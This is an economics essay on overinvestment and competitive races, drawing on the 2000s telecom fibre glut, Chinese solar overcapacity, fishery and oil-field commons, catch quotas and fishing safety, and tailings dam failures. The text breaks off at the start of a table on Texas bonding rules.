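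By April 2001 the long-distance networks were using less than 3% of their capacity. That figure does not account for peak hours or differences between routes, and some people in the industry disputed that there was a glut. eWeek reported that the consultancy TeleChoice had found 63% of the major routes at or near capacity. The two findings may be compatible if TeleChoice counted only fibre that already had equipment attached, since most of the fibre in the ground had none.

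Bad forecasts explain much of the excess. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, blames the widespread belief that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of fibre grew fivefold and demand about fourfold, so the added fibre alone would have left little spare capacity. But better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

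Some companies forecast demand correctly but misjudged their rivals. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, Odlyzko (2023) recalled in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. It also assumed, wrongly, that others would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits, and the new competitors ruined its plan.

Hogendorn (2003), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, doubts that there was too much physical building. Many carriers swapped or leased fibre, so several national networks could share the same cable. He found excessive entry when he counted those shared miles, but not when he counted only the miles each company owned. This fits Odlyzko's figures, in which cable grew only a little faster than demand.

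Investors in companies that made communications equipment lost $793 billion as share prices fell between March 2000 and September 2001. Most of that value was never spent on anything, so the figure greatly overstates the resources wasted. Workers lost out too. Nortel, an equipment maker, announced 49,000 job cuts in 2001, more than half its staff.

Customers who needed long-distance capacity benefited from much lower prices. The annual price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures that Gerena cites. Smaller carriers used the low prices to expand. Households had to wait to benefit, because the builders had concentrated on lines between cities and neglected the connections to homes. Telephone prices for consumers rose by 14% between 1998 and 2001.

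Part of the customers' gain was a loss to the network owners, as with the lower steel price in the first section. The net gain to society was the additional traffic that people could now afford to send. The cables remained after the owners went bankrupt, so new owners could buy them for very little and charge low prices.

People who expect an AI data centre glut to leave something useful behind often point to this fibre, but there is little evidence that later users needed it. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that nobody ever lit much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came along. The empty pipes may have been more valuable, since carriers often laid four and filled only one, and some later pulled new fibre through the rest. This remains an informed guess, and he has asked for real data on it.

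### Chinese solar panels

Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels, and they have built far more factories than they can use. Six of the largest companies lost nearly 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, as Lu (2026) reported in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*. By then, much of the industry had lost money for three years in a row, according to Huang (2026) in *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage*. Plants making polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, were expected to run at about 35% of capacity in October. Their unsold stock equaled more than five months of output at that rate.

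In Mankiw and Whinston's model, free entry drives profit to zero, so it cannot explain three years of losses. Firms must also have misjudged demand or one another, and once they had built the factories, they had little reason to close them. TCL Zhonghuan, one of the six, reported that prices were staying close to cash cost, which is the cost of running a plant, excluding construction. At that price, a company that closes a plant saves almost nothing and gives up its share of any recovery, so each company waits for the others to leave.

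Chinese governments, especially local ones, attracted factories by subsidizing them with cheap land, loans and tax breaks. In the example with seven firms, if the state pays 36 of each firm's set-up cost of 100, nine firms enter and the price falls from 30 to 28. Buyers gain 142 but taxpayers pay 324, so society is 182 worse off than without the subsidy.

Until April 2026, China also gave solar manufacturers a tax rebate on exports, which probably helped foreign buyers as well as the companies. Its cancellation added to the manufacturers' losses (Slav 2026, *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*).

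The losers are therefore shareholders and taxpayers. Lenders may soon lose too, since four of the six companies have debts worth more than 75% of their assets. Buyers of panels around the world gained from the low prices, and people who never bought one gained cleaner air wherever solar power replaced coal. The strongest argument for overbuilding is that firms' mistakes can pay for something that the public needed and the market undersupplied.

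Cleaner air could justify subsidising solar power, but paying for factories is an expensive way to get more panels. In the example, the factory subsidy adds only 2 units of output, at a net cost of 182. A subsidy of 2 on each unit sold would add the same output at a net cost of about 2, because it would attract hardly any extra firms.

The six companies' combined loss fell to about 7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, from an average of 9 billion a quarter in the first half. Their managers expect new national energy standards to force out older plants from January 2027. If the standards do so, panel prices should rise, and buyers will lose some of the discount that investors have been funding.

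## Races to extract a shared resource

Too many fishing boats or oil wells can shrink the natural stock they all compete for, which economists call a common-pool resource. This can do more damage than competition between radio stations, where a new station takes listeners from the others but doesn't reduce the number of people who might listen.

The standard account of the waste comes from Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). Gordon argued that most of what people call overfishing or depletion reflects the fact that the sea yields no rent, meaning income beyond the cost of boats and crews. An owner of a fishing ground would limit the number of boats and keep the rent. When anyone may fish, boats keep arriving as long as the average boat makes money, even if the latest arrivals add nothing to the total catch.

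### Average and marginal yield

Suppose X boats on a fishing ground together catch 100X − X² tonnes a year, and a tonne sells for 1. The average catch per boat is 100 − X tonnes. The marginal catch, the amount one more boat adds to the total, is about 100 − 2X tonnes. This is lower than the average because a new boat leaves fewer fish for the rest.

With 60 boats, the total catch is 2,400 and each boat catches 40. A 61st boat would catch 39, but the other 60 would each catch 1 less, so the total catch would fall by 21. If a boat costs 20 a year, the newcomer would make a profit of 19 and the fishery as a whole would be 41 worse off.

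A single owner would stop at 40 boats, where the marginal catch has fallen to 20. When several people fish, each of them cares about the damage a new boat does to their own boats but not about the damage to other people's. Someone who owns a share s of the fleet therefore stops adding boats when

(1 − s) × average catch + s × marginal catch = cost of a boat

A single owner has an s of 1 and considers only the marginal catch, while a newcomer with one boat among many has an s close to zero and considers almost only the average catch. Three equal users run 20 boats each, or 60 in total. Under open entry, boats keep arriving until there are 80 and the average catch has fallen to 20.

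The table also shows what happens when a boat costs 10. Each boat is assumed to cause harm of 5 to people outside the fishery. A boat that works half the year counts as half a boat.

| Cost of a boat | Who fishes | Boats | Total catch | Profit | Harm to outsiders | Profit minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | One owner | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 20 | Three users | 60 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
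| 20 | Open entry | 80 | 1,600 | 0 | 400 | −400 |
| 10 | One owner | 45 | 2,475 | 2,025 | 225 | 1,800 |
| 10 | Three users | 67.5 | 2,194 | 1,519 | 338 | 1,181 |
| 10 | Open entry | 90 | 900 | 0 | 450 | −450 |

At a cost of 20, the three users catch the same amount as a single owner would, but with 20 more boats. Under open entry, there are twice as many boats as under a single owner, and the catch is a third smaller.

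A single owner of the fishery earns more when boats become cheaper. Under open entry, the lower cost draws in ten more boats, the catch falls from 1,600 to 900, and nobody makes a profit at either the old or the new cost. This differs from a contest for a fixed prize, where a cheaper input does not shrink the prize.

Open entry is worse than no fishing at all, because it harms outsiders and leaves no profit to offset that harm. A single owner also runs slightly more boats than the efficient number, which is 37.5 when each boat costs 20. To bring an open fishery down to that number, the government would have to charge 42.5 per boat, of which 5 is for the harm to outsiders and 37.5 is for the fish that each boat takes from the others.

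These figures describe what the fishing ground can supply year after year. When boats get cheaper, the fleet may land more fish at first, but the catch falls later as the stock thins. The example also assumes a fixed price for fish, though buyers would probably pay a higher price if the catch were smaller.

### Draining an oil field

In the United States, landowners usually own the right to drill beneath their land, but under the rule of capture nobody owns the oil until it comes out of the ground. Oil moves through the rock towards a well, so a landowner who waits may lose it to the neighbours. This gives each landowner a reason to drill quickly.

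Draining an oil field quickly leaves some of the oil behind. Natural gas, much of it dissolved in the oil, helps push the oil up the well. If firms extract the oil too fast, the pressure drops, and the gas separates from the oil and escapes first. The remaining oil thickens, and some of it stays trapped in the rock for good. Firms then have to pump oil that would otherwise have flowed by itself.

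*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes a drilling race at the Hendrick field in West Texas, discovered in 1927. In less than a year, firms had drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 per well. One well per 80 acres would have drained the field rapidly, so seven out of eight wells were unnecessary. The firms also spent $3.8 million in five months on tanks to hold the oil they were rushing to extract. Firms on the neighbouring Yates field, which had more oil, had agreed to limit production, and storage there cost $274,000.

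The amount of oil the race wasted is harder to estimate. In the 1920s a federal board estimated that competing firms recovered only 20–25% of the oil in a field, and that controlled extraction could recover 85–90%. The 85–90% figure was probably much too optimistic. A trade journal estimated in 1957 that firms recovered 44% when they operated a whole field jointly and 39% when they operated only parts of it jointly. Even that smaller gap would be 5 million barrels in a field holding 100 million.

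### Why the owners couldn't agree

The obvious solution is unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all the owners share the net revenue. The operator then has the same incentives as the single owner in the fishing example. Yet by 1947, firms had fully unitised only 12 of about 3,000 American fields.

Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explain why so many owners rejected a deal that would have made them richer as a group. The owners had to fix their shares permanently at the start, because once the operator closed some wells and used others to inject water or gas, nobody could tell whose land the oil came from. But each firm knew most about its own wells, and engineers had to guess what the rock between wells was like. On the Prentice field in Texas, their estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which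 helped delay an agreement for nine years.

Suppose a field would earn 100 under joint operation and 80 if its two owners competed. Each owner has seen good results from its own wells, so it expects to get 52 of the 80. No division of 100 gives both of them 52, so they compete and get 40 each. An equal split of the 100 would have given them 50 each.

Some owners also profited from the race. A firm with a small plot could drain oil from under its neighbours' land while bearing little of the damage to the field, because its share s was close to zero. Large firms bore more of the damage and generally wanted limits on extraction.

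In the East Texas oil field, regulators limited output but divided the permitted amount by well rather than by acre. This gave firms a new reason to drill, and one acre in Kilgore ended up with 27 producing wells. By 1937 the unnecessary wells had cost more than $200 million, according to the American Petroleum Institute. Limits on AI compute could run into a similar problem if developers found other ways to compete.

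Owners agreed much more often when they negotiated before drilling. On federal land, firms typically pooled their leases during exploration, when nobody knew where the oil was, and divided the revenue by acreage. In 1975, fields under full joint operation produced 82% of the oil in Wyoming, where most of the land was federal. The figure was 38% in Oklahoma, where owners of 63% of the acreage could force the rest to join, and 20% in Texas, where everyone had to consent.

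Three states are a small sample, and their fields and firms differed in other ways. However, the owners of older federal fields, who had drilled before they negotiated, got stuck in the same arguments as owners in Texas. This supports the explanation that knowledge of who had the better wells blocked agreement.

Governments couldn't easily impose a solution either. The small firms that refused private deals in Texas also had enough political influence to block a compulsory law for decades. In Oklahoma, where small firms were weaker, the state forced the owners of the West Cement Medrano field into joint operation. The operator closed the wells that released too much gas and pumped the gas back underground, and by 1951 the field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it otherwise would have.

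But joint operation isn't always better. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, point out that the contracts cannot cover everything that might happen and may let too many owners block one another. Some firms that stayed out of these contracts may have had good reasons.

### When users govern themselves

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", although Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that the modern theory is usually credited to Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that the tragedy describes a resource that nobody manages. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects examples of pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries that local users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries.

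About a hundred fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had been fighting over the best fishing spots. They began drawing lots each September and moving along by one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system was easy to enforce because a fisher who found someone else in his spot would complain immediately.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources had several features in common. The resource's boundaries and who could use it were clear, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could take part in changing the rules. The people who checked compliance were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Users also had inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and the government respected their right to organise. Larger systems had several levels, with small groups inside bigger ones.

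These conditions often do not hold. Ostrom described other Turkish fisheries, such as Bodrum, where too many boats competed and the fishers never got the problem under control. The oil fields show a similar contrast. The six firms on the Yates field agreed on limits two months after its discovery, and all of them complied. East Texas had 147 firms within five months, and they never reached a private agreement. Limits on output there worked only while soldiers occupied the field in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933.

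The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* compares Ostrom's work with Libecap's and finds that both stress the group's make-up, what its members know, and whether they share the gains proportionately. Gordon's model therefore describes open entry well but predicts poorly how a small group will behave when it can exclude outsiders and monitor its own members.

### Fishing against the clock

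Ocean fisheries often have hundreds of boats from many ports, and governments usually set the rules. A common rule limits the fleet's total catch and closes the season once the boats reach that limit. This protects the fish but leaves each boat racing for a share of a fixed total. Owners respond with bigger boats and more powerful engines, so the fleet reaches the limit sooner and the season gets shorter.

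The main season for sablefish, a valuable fish caught off the American West Coast, lasted about eight days by the time regulators changed the system, and Alaska's red king crab season lasted four or five. Fishers call such a short season a derby. Scott Campbell Sr., who fished for crab in the Bering Sea for most of his 35-year career, said in KQED's *Study: Program To Protect Fish Is Saving Fishermen's Lives, Too* that many crews worked through storms because those few days brought in their only income for the year.

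Individual catch quotas, also called catch shares, give each permit holder a fixed part of the total catch. A crew that waits for better weather can still catch its quota later. Sablefish boats got such quotas and a seven-month season in 2001.

Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, used this change to test whether the race had made fishers take more risks. They combined fishing trip records with weather data to estimate how likely boats were to set out in strong winds before and after the quotas. The average yearly rate of fishing on windy days fell by 79%.

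Weather contributed to about four out of five fatal accidents on West Coast fishing boats between 2000 and 2009. The rate of Coast Guard-reported safety incidents in the sablefish fishery also fell by 87%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016). This is weaker evidence that quotas prevented accidents, because it only compares the periods before and after quotas, and a 1988 law requiring safety training and emergency equipment had already been making American fishing safer.

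Niaz Dorry, who runs an organisation of small-scale fishers, objected that there are fewer accidents simply because there are fewer boats. Having fewer boats could explain a fall in the number of accidents, but not why the remaining boats avoided bad weather more often.

### Eight fisheries compared

Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022), in *A Safer Catch?*, repeated the exercise for eight American fisheries. Where possible, they compared each one with a similar fishery whose rules had not changed, to separate the effect of the quotas from other trends. They measured the share of trips that began on windy days, so a smaller fleet alone would not lower the figure.

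| Fishery | Days open, before and after | Boats, before and after | Change in windy-day trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Coast sablefish | 8, 214 | 152, 91 | −40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16, 229 | 188, 72 | −44% |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5, 93 | 243, 70 | No clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99, 365 | 240, 232 | −35% (with grouper and tilefish) |
| Atlantic scallops | 365, 365 | 285, 128 | −24% |
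| Pacific whiting | 161, 199 | 34, 23 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365, 365 | 114, 77 | More than +50% |

The new estimate for sablefish is about half the original 79%, but still large. For six years before the full quotas, sablefish boats raced in a short main season and then caught individual allotments in a later "mop-up" season. The rate of windy-day trips was about 70% lower in the mop-up seasons. This is good evidence that the rule changed behaviour, because the same boats fished in both seasons of the same year. Most had only enough quota for a trip or two in the later season, though, so they had little reason to hurry.

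Pfeiffer and her colleagues also estimated that, under the quotas, it took about $30,000 in extra expected revenue to make fishing for sablefish in strong winds as attractive as fishing on a calm day. During the derbies, the expected revenue from a trip had no clear effect on whether a boat went out, probably because missing a day meant losing much of the year's catch.

The groundfish fishery had no derby to end, which helps explain its seemingly contradictory result. Regulators had already spread the catch over the year with limits for every two months. Many of these boats also fished for Dungeness crab and other species without quotas, so they may have scheduled their groundfish trips around the races for those species. The estimate is also less reliable than the others because groundfish boats were already on a different trend from the comparison boats. King crab and whiting boats also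 had other fisheries to get to, so they had reason not to wait even under quotas. The scallop result fits this explanation less well, because boats became more cautious even though their season had been open all year.

Quotas also slow the race in a much larger group of fisheries. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied 39 American fisheries. They matched fisheries that adopted quotas with similar ones that did not, and found that quotas made seasons longer. Smith told Mongabay (*Protecting fish and fishers*, 2017) that this was the first broad, systematic evidence of the effect. There were exceptions where boats catch several species, because some crews hurried to catch the less valuable fish to leave more time for the valuable ones. The study measured when boats landed their fish, not injuries, so the evidence on safety comes mainly from the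 weather studies.

### Smaller fleets and who owns the quotas

The sablefish fleet had been larger than it needed to be. Its capacity fell by about a quarter between 2000 and 2004 on an index based on boat length, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Limited Entry Fixed Gear Permit Stacking Program Review* (2022). Figures in the council's *LEFG Sablefish Permit Stacking Program Review* (2014) imply that the catch rose by about a tenth over the same period.

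A smaller fleet saves money, but some people lose their livelihoods. Critics such as Dorry say quotas force out small fishers and leave fishing rights with a few large owners. The king crab fleet shrank from 243 boats to 70, so the concern about lost work is reasonable.

Ownership of the sablefish fishery hardly became more concentrated. A standard index of inequality rose by less than 5% for permits and less than 10% for boats. But the rules were designed to prevent concentration. A boat can use at most three permits, and many owners have to be on board during fishing. Fisheries without such limits may have had different results.

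Permits are expensive for newcomers even when ownership stays spread out. Between 2012 and 2014, a broker advertised sablefish permits with the smallest quota for roughly $140,000 to $208,000. Buyers pay for the rent that open entry would have destroyed, and most of that money goes to the permit's original recipient.

People who kept their jobs seem to have done reasonably well. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* found that after one switch to tradable quotas, average daily pay fell slightly for captains, crews and boat owners, but pay became more equal and varied less from season to season. Daily pay doesn't reflect the losses of crew members whose boats stopped fishing.

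## Mining waste and dam failures

Mine waste mostly harms people who live downstream, and it may do no damage until decades after the company has sold its metal. Overfishing, by contrast, eventually reduces the fleet's own catches.

To get metal out of ore, a mine crushes the rock, grinds it to sand or powder, and uses water and chemicals to separate out the valuable part, called concentrate, which goes to a smelter. Mines usually pump the rest, called tailings, as a slurry into a reservoir behind a dam, which has to hold them forever. *Mine Tailings Storage* (Roche, Thygesen and Baker, 2017), a report for the United Nations Environment Programme, gives the example of an open-pit mine that each day produces 1,750 tonnes of concentrate and 200,000 tonnes of tailings slurry.

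### From poorer ore to higher dams

The grade of an ore is the share of it that is metal. If a mine recovers all the metal, the tonnes of tailings it leaves for each tonne of metal are

1/grade − 1

For each tonne of metal produced, ore containing 1% metal leaves 99 tonnes of tailings and ore containing 0.5% leaves 199. Real mines leave a little more because they fail to recover some of the metal. These figures exclude the rock that miners dig out to reach the ore.

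Lower-grade ore fills the reservoir faster. Suppose a mine produces 100,000 tonnes of copper a year, its reservoir covers two square kilometres, and a cubic metre holds 1.5 tonnes of tailings. The surface rises by 3.3 metres a year with ore at 1% and by 6.6 metres with ore at 0.5%, so the mine has to raise its dam twice as fast.

Building quickly is most dangerous with the upstream method, in which each new section of the dam rests partly on tailings already in the reservoir. This method is cheap because it needs little material, but the tailings underneath need time to drain and firm up. If they stay wet, they can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. The upstream method accounted for 85% of dams built in the 1920s but 19% of those built in the 2010s, according to the disclosures in Global Tailings Review's *Lessons from Tailings Facility Data Disclosures* (2020).

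### Why miners use poorer ore

A tonne of ore is worth mining if its metal sells for more than the ore costs to dig up and process. So

lowest worthwhile grade = cost per tonne of ore / price per tonne of metal

The table applies this to copper and assumes full recovery. Its costs and prices come from *The Risk, Public Liability, & Economics of Tailings Storage Facility Failures* (Bowker and Chambers, 2015). The middle row is hypothetical.

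| | Cost per tonne of ore | Price per tonne of copper | Lowest worthwhile grade | Tailings per tonne of copper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | $85 | $7,723 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Price of 2000, cost of 1900 | $85 | $3,292 | 2.6% | 38 |
| 2000 | $15 | $3,292 | 0.46% | 218 |

Waste grew because cheaper extraction more than made up for falling metal prices. People often blame the falling prices, but on their own they would have reduced waste, because only rich ore would have been profitable to mine. Bigger open pits and mills cut the cost of handling a tonne of ore so much that miners could profitably use rock they would once have left in the ground. In the 1990s, the world's copper mines raised their metal output by 17% and their ore output by 63%.

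Falling prices may still have made dams less safe by reducing profits. Managing tailings brings in no revenue, so companies are tempted to spend less on it. In 2001 the International Commission on Large Dams warned that cost cutting had left some mining companies without enough engineers to manage their tailings.

Cheaper ore leads to more metal, unlike cheaper guesses in Bitcoin mining, which led to more guesses but no more coins. Little of this benefit is offset by business taken from rival miners, because most mines are too small to affect the world price. If the price does fall slightly, buyers gain what rivals lose. Any excess mining therefore comes mainly from harm that the miner doesn't pay for.

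Suppose ore costs 20 a tonne to mine and process, and the metal sells for 5,000 a tonne. A miner will use ore that is as little as 0.4% metal. If the waste from each tonne of ore does 5 of harm, the efficient minimum grade is 0.5%, and ore between the two grades costs society more than its metal is worth.

### Four dam failures

In *Why have so many tailings dams failed in recent years?*, Armstrong, Petter and Petter (2019) examined the dam failures at Los Frailes in Spain (1998), Mount Polley in Canada (2014), and Samarco (2015) and Brumadinho (2019) in Brazil. Before each failure, the company had raised production, cut costs or done both.

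The Mount Polley dam broke without warning on 4 August 2014 and released at least 25 million cubic metres of tailings and water, some of which reached Quesnel Lake, where salmon spawn, according to Chambers (2015) in *A Review of the "Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach"*. Cornwall (2020) wrote in *A Dam Big Problem* that the failure shocked engineers because many regarded Canada as a leader in dam safety.

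The mine had struggled with poor ore. Bowker and Chambers (2017) found in *In the Dark Shadow of the Supercycle* that it processed 29% more ore in 2013 than in 2006 but got 3.2% less copper from it. An expert panel concluded that the dam would have held, despite a weak layer of glacial sediment beneath it, if the company had followed the original design. Two years before the collapse, the regulator had identified the exact spot where the dam later failed and pressed for a supporting bank of rock, but the company resisted.

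The Samarco dam failure released about 33 million cubic metres of tailings and killed 19 people. The mud travelled about 650 kilometres down the Rio Doce and reached the Atlantic 17 days later. The dam had faulty drains, and its operators had let fine, weak tailings spread into areas where they were not allowed under the plan. They later moved the top of the dam and built over this material. Samarco had borrowed heavily for an expansion in 2010, which left it under pressure to keep producing.

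The Brumadinho dam failure, which killed 270 people, does not fit well with the theory that dams fail because mines fill them too fast. Cornwall describes the mine as decommissioned, so rapid filling was not the immediate trigger, though earlier savings on construction or monitoring may have contributed.

### Managers' bonuses

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that bonuses encourage mine managers to take such risks. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 100,000 each year for saving the company 1 million by putting off work on a dam. The delay adds a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost 500 million. The expected damage is 5 million a year, five times the saving. But a manager who leaves after five years has a 95% chance of collecting every bonus without a failure.

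*Bonus schemes play a role in tailings dams failures*, an article on the study, compares some bonus schemes to company shares combined with a put option, a contract that limits the holder's losses. Under these schemes, managers gain a lot when they beat their targets and lose little when they miss them.

There is little evidence for this explanation. Only two companies, Newmont Goldcorp and AngloGold Ashanti, published enough detail for the researchers to analyse, and neither ran any of the four mines.

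The researchers also chose the four mines because their dams had failed. Raising output and cutting costs are ordinary business goals, so many mines with intact dams have probably done both. If 80% of all mines had done both, four mines picked at random would all fit the pattern 41% of the time. Comparing the four failure cases with similar mines whose dams held would be a much better test.

### A forecast of 11 catastrophic failures

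To look for a pattern across the industry, Bowker and Chambers collected records of 214 failures and accidents at tailings dams from 1940 to 2009. They classed a failure as "very serious" if it released at least a million cubic metres, the spill travelled at least 20 kilometres, or roughly 20 or more people died. Smaller failures counted as "serious" if they released more than 100,000 cubic metres or killed anyone.

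The failures come from mines of many kinds. Copper stands in for mining as a whole because it has the best historical records.

| Decade | Copper ore (billion tonnes) | Very serious failures | Serious failures | Other failures and accidents | Very serious failures per billion tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940s | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 1950s | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1960s | 5.0 | 3 | 4 | 42 | 0.60 |
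| 1970s | 7.4 | 4 | 8 | 38 | 0.54 |
| 1980s | 10.6 | 5 | 9 | 36 | 0.47 |
| 1990s | 16.4 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 0.55 |
| 2000s | 23.7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.30 |

Very serious failures were more common when ore output was higher (a correlation of 0.86) and when ore grade was lower (−0.79). A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 2017, Bowker and Chambers used more complete records and revised these figures to 0.95 and −0.83.

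Bowker and Chambers also multiplied projected ore output for 2010–2019 by the failure rate of the 2000s to forecast 11 very serious failures, at a cost to the public of about $6 billion. In 2017 they raised the number to 13. The final count was 15, according to *No reduction in tailings dam failures over the past two decades*, an article on data from World Mine Tailings Failures, a watchdog group that Bowker runs. By 2017, Bowker and Chambers put the damages from Samarco alone at more than three times the $6 billion they had forecast for the whole decade.

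They were right to expect many more disasters, but this is weak evidence about the cause. They published the first forecast in July 2015, when more than half the decade had passed, and Bowker's own group later counted the disasters. A straight line through the earlier counts, using no information about mining, gave 9.5. Repeating the corrected figure for the 2000s would have given 10, which is almost as close to the final count as 11.

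### Do poorer ore and higher output cause failures?

Seven decades are very few data points, and two things that both grew over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Numbering the decades from 1 to 7 gives a correlation of 0.92 with very serious failures, higher than the original figure for ore output.

If higher output causes failures, failures should have increased most in the decades when output grew fastest. In the table, the correlation between the change in output and the change in failures is about −0.1. Bowker and Chambers later found three more very serious failures in the 2000s, and adding them raises the correlation to about 0.3. A correlation that changes this much with three extra cases can't show whether higher output causes failures. Bowker and Chambers acknowledge that they have not proved causation statistically.

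Including the same three failures raises the rate for the 2000s from 0.30 to 0.42 per billion tonnes of copper ore, so much of the apparent improvement in safety came from missing records. World Mine Tailings Failures measured against all mineral production and found the same rate, 0.09 per billion tonnes, in the 2000s and the 2010s, although the world mined more in the 2010s.

The failure rate per dam would also be useful. Global Tailings Review estimates that the world has about 3,250 active tailings facilities and 8,500 including inactive and closed ones. Fifteen very serious failures in ten years is roughly one a year for every 2,200 active facilities, or for every 5,700 facilities of any kind. Without comparable totals for earlier decades, nobody can say whether this rate has risen. Bowker and Chambers prefer to count failures per tonne because dams vary so much in size.

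Very serious dam failures rose to about one a year during the price boom of the 2000s, from 0.56 a year over the previous half-century. This complicates the idea that low prices cause failures by squeezing profits. Bowker and Chambers explain that high prices led companies to reopen weak mines and push for higher output. The number of active copper mines in one sample of 330 rose from 144 to 226.

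This is plausible, since a higher price also makes lower-grade ore worth mining. But a theory in which both low and high prices cause dam failures is hard to disprove.

### What American dams show

The best data on individual dams come from the United States. *Tailings Dam Failures and Natural Hazards in the US* (2026), an Environmental Protection Agency working paper by Cody Nehiba, covers 864 dams and the 22 incidents they had between 1989 and 2022. Nine were failures, and the other 13 were leaks, overflows and similar events. Because the study starts from a list of dams, it avoids a problem with global data, which are more likely to include a dam if it has failed.

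Nehiba estimated the rate at which dams that have not yet had an incident have their first one. The chance of at least one incident was 0.7% by age 10, 11% by 75 and 21% by 100, though the estimates for very old dams are imprecise. Ageing could therefore cause more failures even if miners stopped cutting corners.

The study found no statistically significant link between incidents and a dam's height or storage capacity. This is weak evidence against the idea that bigger dams are more dangerous, because with so few incidents the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also did not test whether incidents were linked to how fast companies filled their dams, what grade of ore they used or how they paid their managers.

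Dams in densely populated areas had fewer incidents and more frequent inspections. Owners and regulators may take more care where a failure would kill more people, but this is a guess, because inspection frequency had no significant effect of its own on incidents.

Poor engineering and weak regulation could also explain dam failures. The Commission on Large Dams judged that all 221 failures it reviewed in 2001 were avoidable with existing knowledge. In Chile, most of the dams that earthquakes destroyed in the 1960s had been built by the upstream method, a poor choice for an earthquake zone. Financial pressure could still play a part, since a company may skip good engineering to save money and a regulator may allow it. There is good evidence that cheaper extraction produced more waste, but much weaker evidence that it made each tonne more dangerous.

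### What failures cost per tonne of ore

Bowker and Chambers found cost figures for seven very serious failures, which cost $543 million on average. At a rate of 0.1 failures per billion tonnes, that is about 5 cents per tonne mined. Including $18 billion for Samarco raises the figure for the 2010s to about 15 cents.

Copper ore cost roughly $20 a tonne to produce in 2010. The average cost of dam disasters per tonne is small by comparison, so charging it to every miner would hardly change how much ore they dig. The estimate of disaster costs is rough and leaves out slow leaks and many losses that never reached a court, but it would have to be many times too low to change this conclusion.

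The lack of a charge for this risk probably matters more for how companies build and maintain their dams. A minority of bad dams account for most of the risk, and at 15 cents a tonne, a mine that processes 60 million tonnes a year would still pay $9 million annually. If the charge depended on each dam's condition, owners of the worst ones would have a strong reason to repair them.

### Why companies can ignore late harm

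Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but usually nothing more. If damage exceeds the company's assets, the company goes bankrupt and someone else bears the rest. Its expected loss is therefore

probability of failure × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance each year of doing 500 of damage, and the company that owns it is worth 50. The expected harm is 5 a year, but the company's share is only 0.5 because it can't lose more than it is worth. Safety work that costs 1 a year and halves the risk would save society 2.5 a year but the company only 0.25, so the company won't do it. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) calls this the "judgment-proof problem".

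A large company can get the same protection by putting each mine into a subsidiary. Parent companies paid little or nothing in most of the government lawsuits over major dam failures that Bowker and Chambers reviewed. But the protection is only partial. BHP, one of Samarco's owners, had provided $174 million for repairs and compensation by 2017 and still faced a large civil claim.

Delay makes the problem worse, even for companies that expect to survive. At an interest rate of 8%, a repair that will cost 100 in fifty years counts as only about 2 in today's accounts. Discounting is reasonable if a company sets money aside and still exists to spend it, but few people would count on a mining company lasting that long.

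Governments try to deal with this by requiring a clean-up bond, a guarantee that a company provides in advance and forfeits if it leaves the work undone. These bonds are often far too small. American oil and gas wells are a clear example, because an owner has to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, and the cost is fairly predictable.

In 2019 the average bond on federal land was $2,122 a well, while cleaning up a well cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). In 2024 the government raised the minimum bond amounts for the first time in more than 60 years. Bonds fell short of the average plugging cost at 11 of the 13 state agencies studied in *Managing Environmental Liability*.

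### What happened when Texas required insurance

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas company to hold a bond, which it could buy from a private insurer. A fifth of the oil and gas companies took in less than about $27,000 a year, which might not have paid for plugging a single well.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this law to test whether bankruptcy protection had encouraged careless drilling. Each company had to comply when it first renewed its annual licence after March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare similar companies that came under the law at different times.

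In the year the rule took effect, companies' exit rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points from a baseline of about 10%. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows that small companies were much more likely to leave. Each year runs from March to February.

| Company size | Exit rate, 2001 | Exit rate, 2002 | Exit rate, 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
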